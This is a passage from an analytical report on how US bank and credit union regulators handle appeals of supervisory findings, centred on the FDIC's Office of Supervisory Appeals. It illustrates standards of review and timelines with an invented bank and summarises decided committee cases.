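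The Federal Reserve's existing policy bars anyone who reports to the decision-maker from serving on an appeal panel. A panelist who reports to the regional leader would therefore be excluded if the leader had personally made the disputed decision, but could probably serve if the leader had left it to others. The Federal Reserve could fix this quite easily by requiring the first panel to come from a different region.

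### The NCUA's committee and board

Credit unions go through more stages. Under Part 746 of the NCUA's regulations, which the agency adopted in 2017, a credit union must first ask the office that made the finding to reconsider it, and has 30 days to do so. If the office refuses, the credit union can appeal to the Supervisory Review Committee, either directly or after asking the director of the Office of Examination and Insurance for a decision.

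Three people from a pool of at least eight senior NCUA staff hear each case for the committee. The agency's chairman appoints the pool's members for one-year terms. Staff from the office that made the finding can't hear the appeal. A credit union that loses before the committee may appeal to the NCUA's board, whose three seats the President fills with the Senate's consent.

People with authority over supervision take part in almost every stage of an NCUA appeal. The Office of Examination and Insurance sets examination policy for the whole agency, so its director is hardly a neutral reviewer of how examiners applied that policy. The committee's members have no connection with the finding under appeal, but they return to their ordinary jobs at the NCUA afterward. Their terms are also renewable, which the OCC wants to avoid for its own appointees.

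The NCUA board can overrule anyone on the staff, and its members don't depend on the head of examinations for promotion, but the board is also responsible for supervision. A credit union that thinks an examiner misread the agency's policy may do well there, because the board knows what the policy was meant to say, but one that objects to the policy itself will be asking the board to admit its own mistake.

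The board also provides less protection when it has vacancies. In April 2025 President Trump removed two of its three members, which left Chairman Kyle Hauptman to act alone. The chairman appoints the committee's pool, so when he is the only board member, he also hears appeals from the committee's decisions by himself.

The rule could change. The NCUA board has voluntarily joined the other agencies in their latest periodic review of regulations, according to a March notice in the Federal Register (2026). The review does not itself alter a credit union's right to appeal.

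### Independence and expertise

The main argument for keeping appeals inside the agencies is that reviewers need to understand supervision. When the Federal Reserve revised its process, one commenter wanted the Ombudsman or a member of the Board to make the final decision. The Federal Reserve declined because its policy relies on people with specialized expertise. The OCC raised a similar concern about its own proposal, saying that the staff who made a finding often know more about the subject than the Appeals Board would. It said the Appeals Board might therefore introduce errors if it could overturn findings without first identifying a clear mistake.

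This is a serious argument, especially for management ratings. To decide whether Larkmoor's controls deserve a 2 or a 3, a reviewer needs some idea of what controls at other $2 billion banks look like. Examiners see many such banks, but the reports are confidential, so an outsider can't learn the same things by reading. The people outside the agencies who have this knowledge are mostly former examiners, who may sympathize with the agency, or bankers, lawyers and consultants who have been through many examinations on the bank's side and may sympathize with the bank.

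The FDIC now requires each appeals panel to include at least one member with bank supervisory experience and another with industry experience. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) describes the change as potentially "paradigm-shifting". The law firm also judged the FDIC's process the most independent of the three banking agencies'. The OCC's proposal would accept either background, so the Comptroller could appoint two former regulators or two former bankers.

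The expertise a reviewer needs also varies with the dispute. Judging a bank's forecast of its cash needs under stress requires technical knowledge, but a careful lawyer from outside the agency could recognize that examiners had ignored a document or applied a standard the agency had withdrawn.

Reviewers can also get technical help while still making the decision themselves. The OCC plans to provide this help by giving the Appeals Board its own staff, but it estimates only 64 hours of staff support per appeal across both stages. That support would cost about $11,100, while the OCC expects the bank to spend $100,000. With so little staff support, the board would have to rely heavily on the examiners' papers and on what the bank's advisers submitted.

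The Federal Reserve's first panel comes closest to resolving the conflict, because its members are experienced supervisors who didn't work on the case and don't work for the Reserve Bank that did. Its main weakness is that the head of a supervisory division chooses the members, which isn't necessary for the panel to have expertise. The Federal Reserve could keep a list of qualified people from all 12 Reserve Banks and assign them by rotation or at random, leaving out anyone with a conflict of interest. The American Bankers Association's idea of a pool could work the same way at the OCC if the Comptroller filled the pool in advance and did not pick the panel for each case.

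## The FDIC's review committee and its Office of Supervisory Appeals

Of the four agencies, only the FDIC has given people recruited from outside the final decision on appeals, and it has done so twice. For most of the time since 1995, a committee of its own senior officials decided appeals. The agency's board replaced the committee with outside reviewers in January 2021, restored it in May 2022 before the reviewers had considered any appeals, and replaced it again in 2026.

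### The committee, 1995 to 2021

On 21 March 1995 the board created the Supervision Appeals Review Committee (SARC) to comply with section 309. According to the history in the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* (2021), its five members were the Vice Chairperson, the General Counsel, the Ombudsman, and the heads of the agency's supervision and consumer compliance divisions. The FDIC wanted the division heads for their experience, but this meant they could help decide appeals against their own divisions. The agency later added the head of its insurance division and formally barred the two original division heads from voting on such appeals.

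In July 2004 the board removed the division heads and the Ombudsman from the committee. The Ombudsman's role as a neutral go-between for banks conflicted with voting on their appeals. That left three voting members: one inside director, who chaired the committee, and a deputy or special assistant to each of the other two inside directors. An inside director, as JD Supra explains, is a board member other than the Comptroller of the Currency or the Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), who both run other agencies. The General Counsel attended without a vote.

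These changes addressed the most obvious conflict of interest, but committee members were still judging their own agency. The board sets supervisory policy and oversees the divisions that apply it, so a director who ruled for a bank was also faulting an agency they helped run. The other two voting members worked for board directors.

In *Office of Supervisory Appeals*, a statement he made as the FDIC's acting chairman, Travis Hill (2025) pointed out that the committee's members also had numerous other duties and that many had never taken part in a bank examination. Olesiuk (2025), writing for Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for financial reform, made much the same complaint. They agreed about the committee even though Hill wanted a stronger appeals process for banks and Better Markets worries about anything that might weaken supervision.

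### The first Office of Supervisory Appeals

In 2019 the FDIC's Ombudsman held a webinar and met bankers in every FDIC region. Participants wanted a more independent committee whose members knew the subject, and some suggested adding an outsider, such as a retired banking lawyer or a former regulator. They also noted that an outsider would see confidential information and might have conflicts of interest.

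In August 2020, the FDIC proposed hiring outsiders as part-time, temporary employees of a new Office of Supervisory Appeals. Because they would be employees, the agency's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest would apply to them, and appeals would stay inside the agency, as section 309 requires. According to ABA Banking Journal (2020), Chairman Jelena McWilliams argued that a fair process would make examiners across the country more consistent and the agency more accountable.

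The FDIC received fifteen comment letters, most of them supportive. It had asked whether the Chairperson or the board should review the Office's decisions before the Office issued them, and most commenters thought that would undermine the Office's independence. One trade association pointed out that the board also reviews judges' recommended decisions in enforcement cases, so directors who had already ruled on a related appeal might have made up their minds.

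The final design gave the reviewers a fair amount of protection. They had to be former government officials with supervisory or examination experience, and they would serve limited terms. A panel of three or five would hear each appeal, and the Office alone would choose its members. Anything that examiners or the bank sent to the Office would also go to the other side. Several commenters wanted bankers and banking lawyers to be eligible too, but the FDIC promised only to view industry experience favorably.

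The board adopted the guidelines on 19 January 2021, the day before a new president took office. The vote was 3 to 1, according to regreport.info's *FDIC revises guidelines on appeals of material supervisory findings* (2021), and Martin Gruenberg, a former chairman, voted against. In a statement the FDIC published that day, he criticized the plan's "striking vagueness". The guidelines did not say who would appoint the Office's director, who would select the reviewers, or where the Office would sit within the agency. Gruenberg also objected that former bankers could take a temporary job at the FDIC and substitute their judgment for that of career examiners. He argued that section 309 implicitly requires independence from both the banking industry and supervisors, and that the SARC provided both.

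The complaint about vagueness was fair, because whoever hires the reviewers has a great deal of influence over an appeals office. The legal argument is weaker, because Section 309 defines independence by whom the reviewer reports to, and its definition doesn't mention the industry. But a part-time reviewer who hopes for consulting work from banks has a reason to please them, whatever the statute requires.

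The FDIC took until December 2021 to staff the Office, and the SARC continued to hear appeals in the meantime. The Office became fully operational on 6 December, according to regreport.info's *Office of supervisory appeals gets down to work* (2021).

### Abolished before its first appeal

McWilliams left the FDIC in February 2022, and Gruenberg became acting chairman. On 17 May, when the Office had been open for 162 days, the board restored the SARC with the same membership rules as before.

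The board's main argument was about accountability. In its revised *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* (2022), the FDIC argued that having a board member on the committee kept responsibility for supervisory decisions with the board and made the process more credible. This argument has some merit. If a panel wrongly restores a bank's rating and the bank later fails, the deposit insurance fund bears the loss and Congress will want an explanation from the board, but the part-time reviewers who made the decision may have left years earlier.

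The FDIC also argued that board-level review was more independent. It is more independent of division heads, because a board member outranks all of them and can overrule one without risking a career. But that is little help to a bank that objects to how examiners have been applying a policy with the board's encouragement.

Staffing was another concern. In *Amendments to the Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, a memo recommending the change to the board, FDIC General Counsel Pettway (2022) warned that it could be hard to recruit and keep good people for part-time, temporary work. The Office had reviewers at the time, but the worry about future staffing had some basis, since the FDIC acknowledged in 2025 that hiring only former government officials had limited its pool of candidates. The FDIC could have widened that pool in 2022 without abolishing the Office.

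Pettway also thought the SARC would cost less, because banks had filed only 51 appeals with it in fifteen years, while the FDIC conducted 113,448 examinations. The memo gave no estimate of the saving. The Office's reviewers worked intermittently, so they probably did not cost much when there were no appeals to review.

When the FDIC eliminated the Office, it also dropped the rule that the Office must share with the bank its communications with examiners. The FDIC said such a rule was no longer appropriate given the "broad responsibilities" that SARC members had in their normal duties. That reason is practical, but it also supports the critics' case, because the people deciding appeals dealt with the supervisory staff in their ordinary work, and a bank would no longer have a right to know what they discussed about its appeal.

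The change took effect on the day of the vote. The FDIC invited comments afterward, saying it had no legal duty to do so. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for smaller banks, protested that its members never had a meaningful chance to use the Office. Its president, Rebeca Romero Rainey, also noted that the FDIC lacked a bipartisan board. She said the FDIC's decision "calls into question its commitment to a more independent supervisory appeals process", according to TCM Bank's *ICBA speaks out against FDIC supervisory appeals reversal* (2022).

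The timetable supports the first complaint. After a bank received its examination report, it and the Division Director could take up to 135 days between them before an appeal reached the Office. If the report came on the day the Office opened and both sides used their full time, the appeal would have arrived on 20 April 2022, less than four weeks before the board abolished the Office. A bank that moved faster, or whose dispute was already under way in December, could have filed sooner. But the lack of appeals in those five months is very weak evidence of whether banks wanted the Office.

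In October 2022 the FDIC proposed adding the Ombudsman to the restored committee as a non-voting member, to balance the perspectives on it. The FDIC had rejected the same idea in 2004, and in January 2021 it had refused a bank's request to give the Ombudsman a similar seat on the Office's panels. The guidelines it issued in December 2022 added the Ombudsman to the committee and also required the SARC to share the information it considered with both sides, which restored much of what the board had removed that May.

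### The second Office

On 15 July 2025 the board proposed to bring the Office back. Hill wanted an "independent, apolitical, and consistent" process. Hill argued that outside recruits would be less likely to know the people involved in a dispute, and that reviewers on limited terms would be less likely to decide cases with their long-term careers in mind. They could also give each case proper attention because appeals would be their only task.

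By then the SARC had become harder to defend as a source of varied, senior opinion. Only three directors voted at a board meeting on 22 January 2026, the day the board adopted the new guidelines, according to a Federal Register notice. They were Comptroller Jonathan Gould, CFPB acting director Russell Vought and Hill, the only inside director of the three. Under the committee rules that the board restored in 2022, the Chairperson could name alternates to vacant seats, so one person could have chosen all three voting members.

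The July proposal drew eight comment letters, including several from trade groups. Almost all backed the plan but asked for changes. The American Bankers Association called the Office a "crucial backstop" (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA supports creation of independent office to oversee FDIC supervisory appeals*, 2025). ICBA (2025) backed the proposal and asked for reviewers with community banking experience, though it would have preferred an appeals office at the FFIEC, the council of regulators.

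Better Markets liked the idea of professional reviewers but thought an office was excessive for so few cases. Olesiuk counted nine SARC decisions since 2021 and suggested hiring former supervisors on contract instead. Since the FDIC planned to use part-time staff, the two sides may have disagreed less about cost than it seemed.

Commenters disagreed more about who should be eligible. Better Markets opposed letting former bankers without supervisory experience overturn examiners' findings, arguing that they would lack an examiner's training and have a conflict of interest. Other commenters wanted at least one person from the industry on every panel. The FDIC agreed to require industry experience on each three-member panel, in addition to the supervisory experience it had already proposed requiring. Work for a company that serves banks counts as industry experience. The FDIC also agreed to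 publish the reviewers' backgrounds. It declined to require community bank experience but will favor it, because community banks have filed the vast majority of appeals.

The guidelines were to take effect once the Chairperson determined that the Office was ready, according to Reed (2026), in *Amendments to the FDIC's Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, a memo from the General Counsel. That took until 4 August 2026, when the FDIC named three reviewing officials:

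- Tim Ayala was most recently chief risk officer of Pinnacle Financial Partners, a $54 billion institution in Nashville, and previously worked for a fintech lender. At the FDIC, Ayala was an examiner and held senior posts in Washington and four regions.
- John Conneely spent 35 years in bank supervision and regulation. After becoming an FDIC examiner in New York in 1989, Conneely rose to run the agency's Chicago region and then its division for large, complex institutions.
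- Duke Sheow was most recently a senior managing director at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and before that an executive at several banks. Sheow had also been an examiner at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

All three are former FDIC examiners. Their background should reassure Better Markets, which feared panels of bankers who had never examined a bank. It fits less well with Hill's hope that outside recruits would have few ties to the people whose work they review. Conneely, for example, used to head one of the three divisions whose findings the Office now reviews.

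Federal ethics rules cover some of these conflicts, and the FDIC expects reviewers to step aside where an apparent conflict would undermine confidence in the result. One commenter wanted firmer rules that would keep former FDIC examiners off panels for three years and permanently bar anyone who had examined the appealing bank from hearing its case. The FDIC refused because it thought such bans would make the Office too hard to staff.

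The Office has only three reviewers, so a single recusal leaves it without a full panel. If a reviewer is unavailable, the FDIC's Chairperson can let the remaining two decide or appoint a temporary replacement for up to 120 days. The guidelines were probably written with vacancies and illness in mind, but a recusal would presumably count too. The Chairperson could then choose a reviewer for a particular case, which an independent office should prevent. A larger pool of part-time reviewers would mostly solve this, and would cost little while they had no cases.

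### How an appeal reaches a decision

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented $2 billion bank, is a state bank supervised by the FDIC, and the Division Director has upheld its management rating of 3. Larkmoor files an appeal with the Office, which sends copies to the Director and the Ombudsman. Each then has 30 days to submit views. If Larkmoor or the FDIC's staff ask to argue the case orally, the panel must let them, in person or remotely.

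Larkmoor has no right to demand the examiners' internal files. It normally can't introduce evidence that it didn't show the Director, unless the panel agrees and gives the Director time to respond. But it is entitled to whatever the division submits and a written account of anything substantive that supervisory staff tell the panel about the appeal, subject to legal limits on disclosure. The Ombudsman checks that both sides have the material.

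The panel makes its own judgment without deferring to either side, although Larkmoor has the burden of proof. The FDIC will ask Larkmoor whether the redactions hide its identity well enough, then publish the decision without the bank's name. Later appellants can cite the decision as precedent, as they can SARC decisions.

It is too early to judge the Office by its results, because the panel would have until 17 December 2026 to decide even an appeal filed on the day the Office opened.

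The Office reports directly to the Chairperson's office. This answers one of Gruenberg's questions from 2021, but the Chairperson also leads the agency whose findings are under appeal. Reviewers serve fixed terms, but the guidelines don't specify their length, whether they are renewable, or on what grounds the FDIC could dismiss a reviewer. Commenters on the 2020 proposal had suggested staggered terms, a five-year maximum and a ban on renewal. Without such rules, a reviewer who wants another term may have reason to avoid annoying the Chairperson.

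### What the Legal Division can change

The FDIC's lawyers have more say over the Office's decisions than its name suggests. They advise the panel, as one would expect, but the guidelines also give the Legal Division three powers of its own:

1. It can rule that an appeal, or an issue within one, is ineligible for review.
2. If an appeal seeks to change FDIC policy or raises a new policy question, it refers the matter to the Chairperson's office.
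3. It checks each decision before release. If it finds a conflict with the law or FDIC policy, it notifies the Chairperson's office and the panel must revise the decision.

The 2021 guidelines also let the lawyers require revisions, but they gave the first Office more control over policy questions in its cases. The Office referred those questions to the Chairperson, with the lawyers' agreement. Now the lawyers make the referral and only have to notify the second Office first, with a written explanation.

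Raice and Nofziger (2025), two lawyers at Pryor Cashman, made the sharpest criticism. They argued that the Office should be the highest authority on appeals and settle procedural questions itself. They objected that the Legal Division could require changes to a draft "in secret", without telling the bank or hearing its response, and suggested that this might violate section 309, which calls for an independent process.

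The FDIC replied that the panel exercises independent judgment, but within the law and the policies set by the board. The lawyers keep decisions inside those limits and will not "exercise supervisory judgment or opine on the merits". Lawyers who helped make the disputed finding may not take part. The agency did agree to require the Legal Division to consult the Office on procedural questions and to give the bank a written explanation when it rules an issue ineligible. But the division's advice to the panel on policy remains confidential under attorney-client privilege.

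This probably doesn't violate section 309, because lawyers with no part in the case don't report to the official who made the finding. The FDIC also has a good reason to want some check, since without one, two reviewers could effectively rewrite a policy for a single bank while every other bank still had to follow the original.

But the guidelines define "policy" to include examination manuals and other written publications, many of which use broad language. Suppose a manual calls for an emergency funding plan suited to a bank's size, and the panel finds that Larkmoor's brief plan is good enough. A lawyer might object that the manual requires more detail. To settle that, someone has to decide what a bank like Larkmoor needs, which is a supervisory judgment even if the lawyer calls it a question of consistency with policy.

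Larkmoor might never learn that this had happened, because the guidelines don't require the FDIC to disclose that a panel changed its decision at the lawyers' request. The agency could keep the legal check and remove most of the suspicion by requiring the Legal Division to identify the provision that the draft contradicts, and by publishing that explanation with the final decision. If the lawyers couldn't identify one, the panel's view would stand.

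### Independence that a new board can repeal

The FDIC has repeatedly rewritten its rules on who hears appeals. The main versions differ in who decides, the Ombudsman's role, and whether the bank has a right to see what examiners tell the reviewers.

| Guidelines | Who makes the final decision | Ombudsman | Right to see what examiners submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | Five senior officials, including two division heads | Member | No |
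| July 2004 | One inside director and two directors' deputies | Removed | No |
| January 2021 | Three or five outside reviewers | Submits views | Yes |
| May 2022 | As in 2004 | Submits views | No |
| December 2022 | As in 2004 | Non-voting member | Yes |
| January 2026 | Three outside reviewers | Submits views | Yes |

Every version was meant to satisfy section 309, which leaves much of the design to the board. The board could switch between versions by majority vote, and in May 2022 it did so with immediate effect. The Office had not yet made any decisions, so the board could not cite bad ones to justify the change. The board's leadership, however, had changed. Boards led by chairs whom President Trump had appointed created the Office in 2021 and again in 2026, and a board led by a Democrat abolished it in 2022.

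This makes it hard for the Office to be as apolitical as Hill wants, even if its reviewers ignore politics. Both the reviewers and the banks know that another board could end the reviewers' jobs, perhaps after an election or a decision it disliked. An appeal can take 210 days from the first request for reconsideration, so a bank that starts one shortly before a change of leadership can't be sure who will decide it. The 2026 guidelines have no provision for pending appeals if a board abolishes the Office.

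Flexible rules have some advantages. The board removed the division heads from the committee in 2004 without waiting for Congress. If Congress had written the 1995 committee into law, banks might still be appealing to the heads of the divisions that examined them. The board also used lessons from the first Office when it designed the second. Guidelines can also last when both parties accept them, as the SARC's voting membership did from 2004 until 2021.

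The FDIC could keep most of that flexibility and still make the Office harder to abolish on short notice. It could commit to seeking public comment before changing who decides appeals, delaying any such change for a year, and letting existing panels finish their cases. A determined board could still repeal those commitments, but it would have to do so openly, and banks with pending appeals would have a stronger complaint if it broke them.

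## How reviewers decide, with three decided appeals

Even a panel with no ties to the examiners will side with them in close cases if its rules require it to. The standard of review sets how much weight the panel gives the examiners' judgment. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is balanced, and the rules on the record limit which facts and documents the panel may consider.

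### Fresh review and deferential review

In de novo review, the reviewer decides the question afresh. The OCC, borrowing from a 2009 federal court ruling, defines this as considering the matter "as if no decision had been rendered below". In deferential review, the reviewer asks only whether the first decision was reasonable, or free of clear error. If so, that decision stands, even if the reviewer would have decided differently.

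Suppose examiners give Larkmoor, the invented $2 billion bank, a 3 for management because its emergency funding plan was two pages long, two internal audits were late, and several hundred customers received wrong figures for their borrowing costs. Larkmoor replies that it holds far more cash than similar banks, that its directors had replaced the auditor before the examination, and that one software error caused all the wrong figures.

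If a reviewer thinks a 2 is the better rating but can see why an experienced examiner would choose a 3, Larkmoor gets its 2 back under de novo review but keeps the 3 under deferential review. This matters especially for management ratings, because an examiner can usually defend a 3.

At the FDIC, the Division Director must review a finding afresh, as the panel at the Office of Supervisory Appeals does. The 2026 guidelines also changed what reviewers compare a finding with. The old committee, the SARC, tested findings for consistency with the FDIC's "policies, practices, and mission". The Office's test mentions only the agency's written policies, so examiners may find it harder to defend a rating by citing an unwritten practice.

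The Office must also consider how reasonable each side's position is. According to the Federal Register notice, one commenter asked the FDIC to set specific parameters for this, but the final guidelines don't define reasonableness.

At the Federal Reserve, only the first panel makes its own determination. The final panel considers whether that decision was reasonable. It looks for a "clear error of judgment" and can affirm the decision even if the record would also support the opposite conclusion. A commenter asked for de novo review at both stages, but the Federal Reserve replied that the final panel's role is to correct errors, like an appeals court.

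The OCC's 2013 guidance doesn't specify which standard of review the Ombudsman or the Deputy Comptroller should use. A national bank that appeals today therefore can't tell whether it must show that a rating is wrong or that it is clearly wrong. The Ombudsman may well have always reviewed cases de novo (afresh), but nobody outside the agency can be sure. The OCC now thinks the lack of a stated standard has discouraged appeals, and its February proposal would require de novo review by both the Deputy Comptroller and the new Appeals Board.

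### Who loses a tie

At the FDIC, the bank has the burden of proof on every issue, including whether it filed on time. Two commenters wanted the agency to carry the burden instead, and one argued that a bank with the burden can win only if the examiners are clearly wrong. That overstates the problem if the panel decides by a preponderance of the evidence, because the bank then has to show only that its position is more likely than not to be true. The FDIC declined to write that standard into its guidelines but described it as generally consistent with them and with how the SARC had decided appeals.

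The Federal Reserve's first panel asks whether a preponderance of the evidence supports the examiners' finding. Read strictly, this standard means the bank should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the OCC's proposal, its Appeals Board would weigh both sides' arguments equally, but the agency's explanation doesn't cover what happens if the arguments are equally strong.

The table applies the FDIC's and Federal Reserve's rules to Larkmoor's management rating. "Upheld" means the rating of 3 stands, and the last column assumes the bank has already lost its appeal to the first panel.

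| What the reviewers conclude | FDIC panel | Federal Reserve, first panel | Federal Reserve, final panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 fits the evidence better | Bank wins | Bank wins | Upheld, unless the first panel's decision was unreasonable |
| The evidence is evenly balanced | Upheld | Bank should win | Upheld |
| A 3 fits the evidence better | Upheld | Upheld | Upheld |

Ties are rare when a dispute is about numbers. They are probably more common for management ratings, where a panel may find both positions equally reasonable. In those cases, putting the burden on the bank restores some of the deference that de novo review is supposed to remove.

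The FDIC defends its rule by noting that whoever appeals must normally show that the decision was wrong. But the comparison with courts is imperfect, because a company that appeals a court judgment has usually had a trial before a neutral judge, while a bank that appeals to the Office has been heard only by the division that examined it.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which the FDIC would first have to show that it had legal authority for the finding and that the finding was consistent with that authority. The bank could then rebut it. This would require little work from examiners who had explained their reasons properly in the report.

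### Old facts and new evidence

Both the FDIC's guidelines and the OCC's proposal generally limit review to the facts as they stood when the examiners made their finding. If Larkmoor adopts a thorough funding plan a month after receiving its report, the FDIC panel must ignore it when reviewing the disputed rating, though the plan may help at the next examination.

This limit makes sense because, if later repairs counted, a bank could fix a problem, appeal, and erase a rating that was right when the examiners gave it. But it also means a bank can win a de novo appeal only by showing that the examiners were wrong at the time. A bank that was badly run when it was rated in January but is well run by August will lose, even though the rating is out of date.

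Suppose Larkmoor finds board minutes from before the examination that prove its directors had discussed the late audits. The FDIC panel can consider facts that come to light later, so finding the minutes late doesn't rule them out. But if the Division Director never saw them, Larkmoor needs the panel's permission to use them.

The Federal Reserve sets an earlier cut-off. Unless the first panel finds good cause, the bank may submit only facts and data that examiners had access to before they delivered the written finding. But the panel itself can look for more facts, ask outsiders for their views, or send the finding back to the examiners to consider additional evidence. The final panel must use the record that the first panel had.

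The OCC's Appeals Board could let either side add to the record if fairness required it. The agency admits that the board might then overturn a finding because of evidence the examiners never saw. It accepts this because reaching the right conclusion about a bank's safety can matter more than deciding whether the examiners made a mistake. The FDIC, by contrast, treats the Office as an appellate body, which normally wouldn't take new evidence.

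A bank also needs to know what evidence the agency has. The Federal Reserve refused to give banks the whole record because it often includes many confidential working papers with no bearing on the appeal. Instead, the first panel must identify the information it relied on. If the bank asks within seven days of receiving the decision, the panel must also provide that information as far as the law permits. The bank may therefore see some of the evidence against it only after the first panel has ruled against it, when it can no longer add new facts.

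Comparisons with other banks raise a similar problem, since the examiners may think Larkmoor's controls are weaker than those at banks whose reports Larkmoor cannot read. The Federal Reserve can use another institution's confidential information in an appeal only if it puts the information in the record and gives it to the appealing bank, with redactions and subject to the Federal Reserve's disclosure rules. This safeguard is sensible, but heavy redactions could leave the bank with little to rebut.

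### Policies that the panel can't question

Even a reviewer who owes the examiners no deference may have to follow the policy they applied. If an FDIC manual clearly requires a detailed funding plan from every bank of Larkmoor's size, Larkmoor can argue that its plan is detailed enough, but not that its large cash holdings make a detailed plan unnecessary.

This limit existed before the Office did. In February 2026 the FDIC (2026) issued a SARC decision on an appeal in which a bank had asked, among other things, for changes to the rules on nonaccrual loans. These are loans on which a bank stops recording interest as income because it doubts that the borrower will pay. The committee did not address that request because it had no power to change the rules.

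The limit is reasonable for binding regulations, which a panel shouldn't rewrite for one bank. It is harder to justify for guidance, which is not supposed to bind banks. A commenter asked the FDIC to clarify that examiners would not base findings on a bank's failure to follow non-binding guidance, but the final guidelines include no such assurance. A bank may therefore have to prove it complied with a document it had no legal duty to follow.

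A change in policy can therefore help banks more than a change in the standard of review. In August, the OCC and FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A panel that must follow agency policy now has stronger grounds to reject a finding about paperwork that poses no such risk. But if a future administration tightened the standards again, the panel would have to follow the new standards too.

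### Private conversations with examiners

An ex parte contact is a private conversation between one side and the decision-maker. In a bank appeal, a reviewer might phone an examiner to ask what a working paper means, and the examiner might add that the bank's chief executive has always been difficult. If the bank doesn't hear about the call, it can't correct the remark.

One commenter wanted the FDIC to prohibit these conversations. The FDIC instead requires the Office to give the bank a written account of them and explain any redactions. It expects the bank to receive the material in time to prepare for an oral presentation or, if there isn't one, before the panel meets.

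This rule only partly covers state regulators, who often examine the same banks. If the FDIC division includes a state regulator's views in its submission, the bank sees them. But the FDIC won't promise to share everything a state regulator tells it, because state law may forbid that.

The Federal Reserve's first panel may ask the examiners who made the finding for their views. Its decision must identify the information it relied on, which gives the bank some protection. But an informal remark could influence the panel without appearing in the decision, and the bank might never learn of it. The FDIC's rule is better on this point because it covers what supervisory staff told the panel, whether or not the panel acknowledges relying on it.

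### Larkmoor's appeal, date by date

Suppose Larkmoor, a state bank that the FDIC supervises, receives its examination report on 11 January 2027. The table assumes that everyone uses the full time allowed and that documents arrive the day they are sent.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor asks the Division Director to review the rating | 60 days from receiving the report | 12 March 2027 |
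| The Director decides | 45 days | 26 April |
| Larkmoor appeals to the Office | 30 days | 26 May |
| The Director and the Ombudsman submit views | 30 days from the appeal | 25 June |
| The panel meets | 90 days from the appeal | 24 August |
| The panel sends Larkmoor its decision | 45 days from the meeting | 8 October |

The request in March matters most because Larkmoor can later appeal to the Office only on matters it raised with the Director. If it saves its best arguments for the independent panel, it may not be able to use them. In the request, Larkmoor must describe the dispute in detail, cite the policies it relies on, and explain how the outcome would materially affect it. It must also confirm that its directors or senior managers authorized the request.

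Larkmoor should also try to settle the dispute with the examiners or the regional office, but it doesn't have to do so before filing. If talks are going well as 12 March approaches, it can ask for an extension. Without an extension, it should file by that date even if talks are continuing.

The Director can also send the case straight to the Office without deciding it. If the Director did so on the day the request arrived, Larkmoor would get its answer up to 75 days sooner but lose the chance to persuade the Director. That may be worthwhile for a bank that expects the Director to side with the examiners.

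Unless someone shortens the process, Larkmoor waits almost nine months after receiving its report for a decision. Banks with a composite rating of 3 are examined every year, so examiners could be preparing for their next visit before the panel has ruled on the last one. Larkmoor might win back its 2 in October and receive a new rating soon afterward.

### A chairman who was not an executive

In case 2023-01, the FDIC's *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* resolved a question about loans to a bank's chairman in the bank's favor.

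The Federal Reserve's Regulation O restricts what banks may lend to their own insiders, and the FDIC applies it to the banks it supervises. The limits are especially tight for executive officers. A bank may generally lend an executive officer no more than the higher of $25,000 or 2.5 percent of the bank's capital and surplus, up to a maximum of $100,000. A chairman counts as an executive officer unless the board has formally excluded him from major policymaking outside his role as a director and he does not in fact take part in it.

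The bank had bought two lines of credit from another bank, one to its own chairman and the other to a company he owned. The board had passed a resolution every year excluding him from policymaking, but he sat on its loan, investment and marketing committees. In 2023, examiners concluded that his committee work made him an executive officer and that the loans broke the rule.

Both sides agreed on the relevant facts. The bank argued that directors on committees normally approve large loans and monitor compliance, and that the chairman didn't supervise staff or run the business. It also cited state corporate law and the FDIC's own examination manual. The examiners replied that the chairman had served on the committees continuously and had helped direct the bank's lending and investment strategy. They relied on a 1990 letter from the OCC and a 1993 opinion by Federal Reserve staff.

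The committee accepted that the definition was ambiguous. Since it found no definitive guidance from the agencies, it followed the plain meaning of the text. The chairman took part in what one could reasonably call policymaking, but apparently only as a director. The committee therefore reversed the finding and suggested that the FDIC's supervisors clarify the rule for other banks.

The published decision leaves out the bank's name and location. A press release from the law firm Igler & Pearlman (2024), which appears to describe the same case, identifies the client as a Florida community bank and the losing side as the FDIC's Atlanta office.

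This was a favorable case for a bank. The burden of proof mattered little because nobody disputed the facts, and the committee didn't need an examiner's experience to read a definition. But the new Office might not decide a similar case, because the FDIC's lawyers could treat an unsettled definition as a new policy question and refer it to the Chairperson's office.

### A 4 for management and a 2 for everything else

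In case 2023-03, the FDIC lowered the bank's management rating from 3 to 4 on 31 July 2023, without waiting for an ongoing examination to finish. The bank's other five component ratings were all 2. The FDIC's *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* (2024) upheld the downgrade the following March.

The bank argued that management could not deserve a 4 when every other part of the bank was satisfactory. It also said it had largely corrected the problems or that they were too minor to justify the rating. Its auditors had criticized its internal controls but had also approved its financial statements without qualification.

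The examiners described a bank that had expanded quickly without adequate controls and kept repeating its mistakes. Its outside auditors had given adverse opinions on its internal controls for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The examiners had also found repeated weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering program.

The bank's best argument came from the FDIC's examination manual, which describes a management rating of 4 as one where problems require immediate action "to preserve the soundness of the institution". The committee acknowledged that the examiners had presented no evidence of such a need. But it noted that this was only one of several differences between a 3 and a 4, and that the FDIC did not in practice require evidence for every part of a rating's description.

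The committee also questioned the timing of the downgrade, because the examiners finished their on-site work just two weeks later and could have waited to consider all their findings. Still, it thought an early downgrade could sometimes be appropriate. It noted that the bank appeared to have made meaningful progress, but it considered only the facts at the time of the downgrade. It concluded that the bank had not provided enough evidence to overturn the rating.

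The decision is defensible, since three years of adverse audit opinions are a serious sign of bad management. But the burden of proof can matter a great deal. If the examiners had been required to prove that a 4 was right, the rating might have been left at 3, because evidence was lacking on the most alarming part of the definition of a 4. The Office's narrower test could also have helped the bank, because the manual is a written policy, while the committee relied on the FDIC's practice to answer the bank's best argument.

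### Waccamaw Bank

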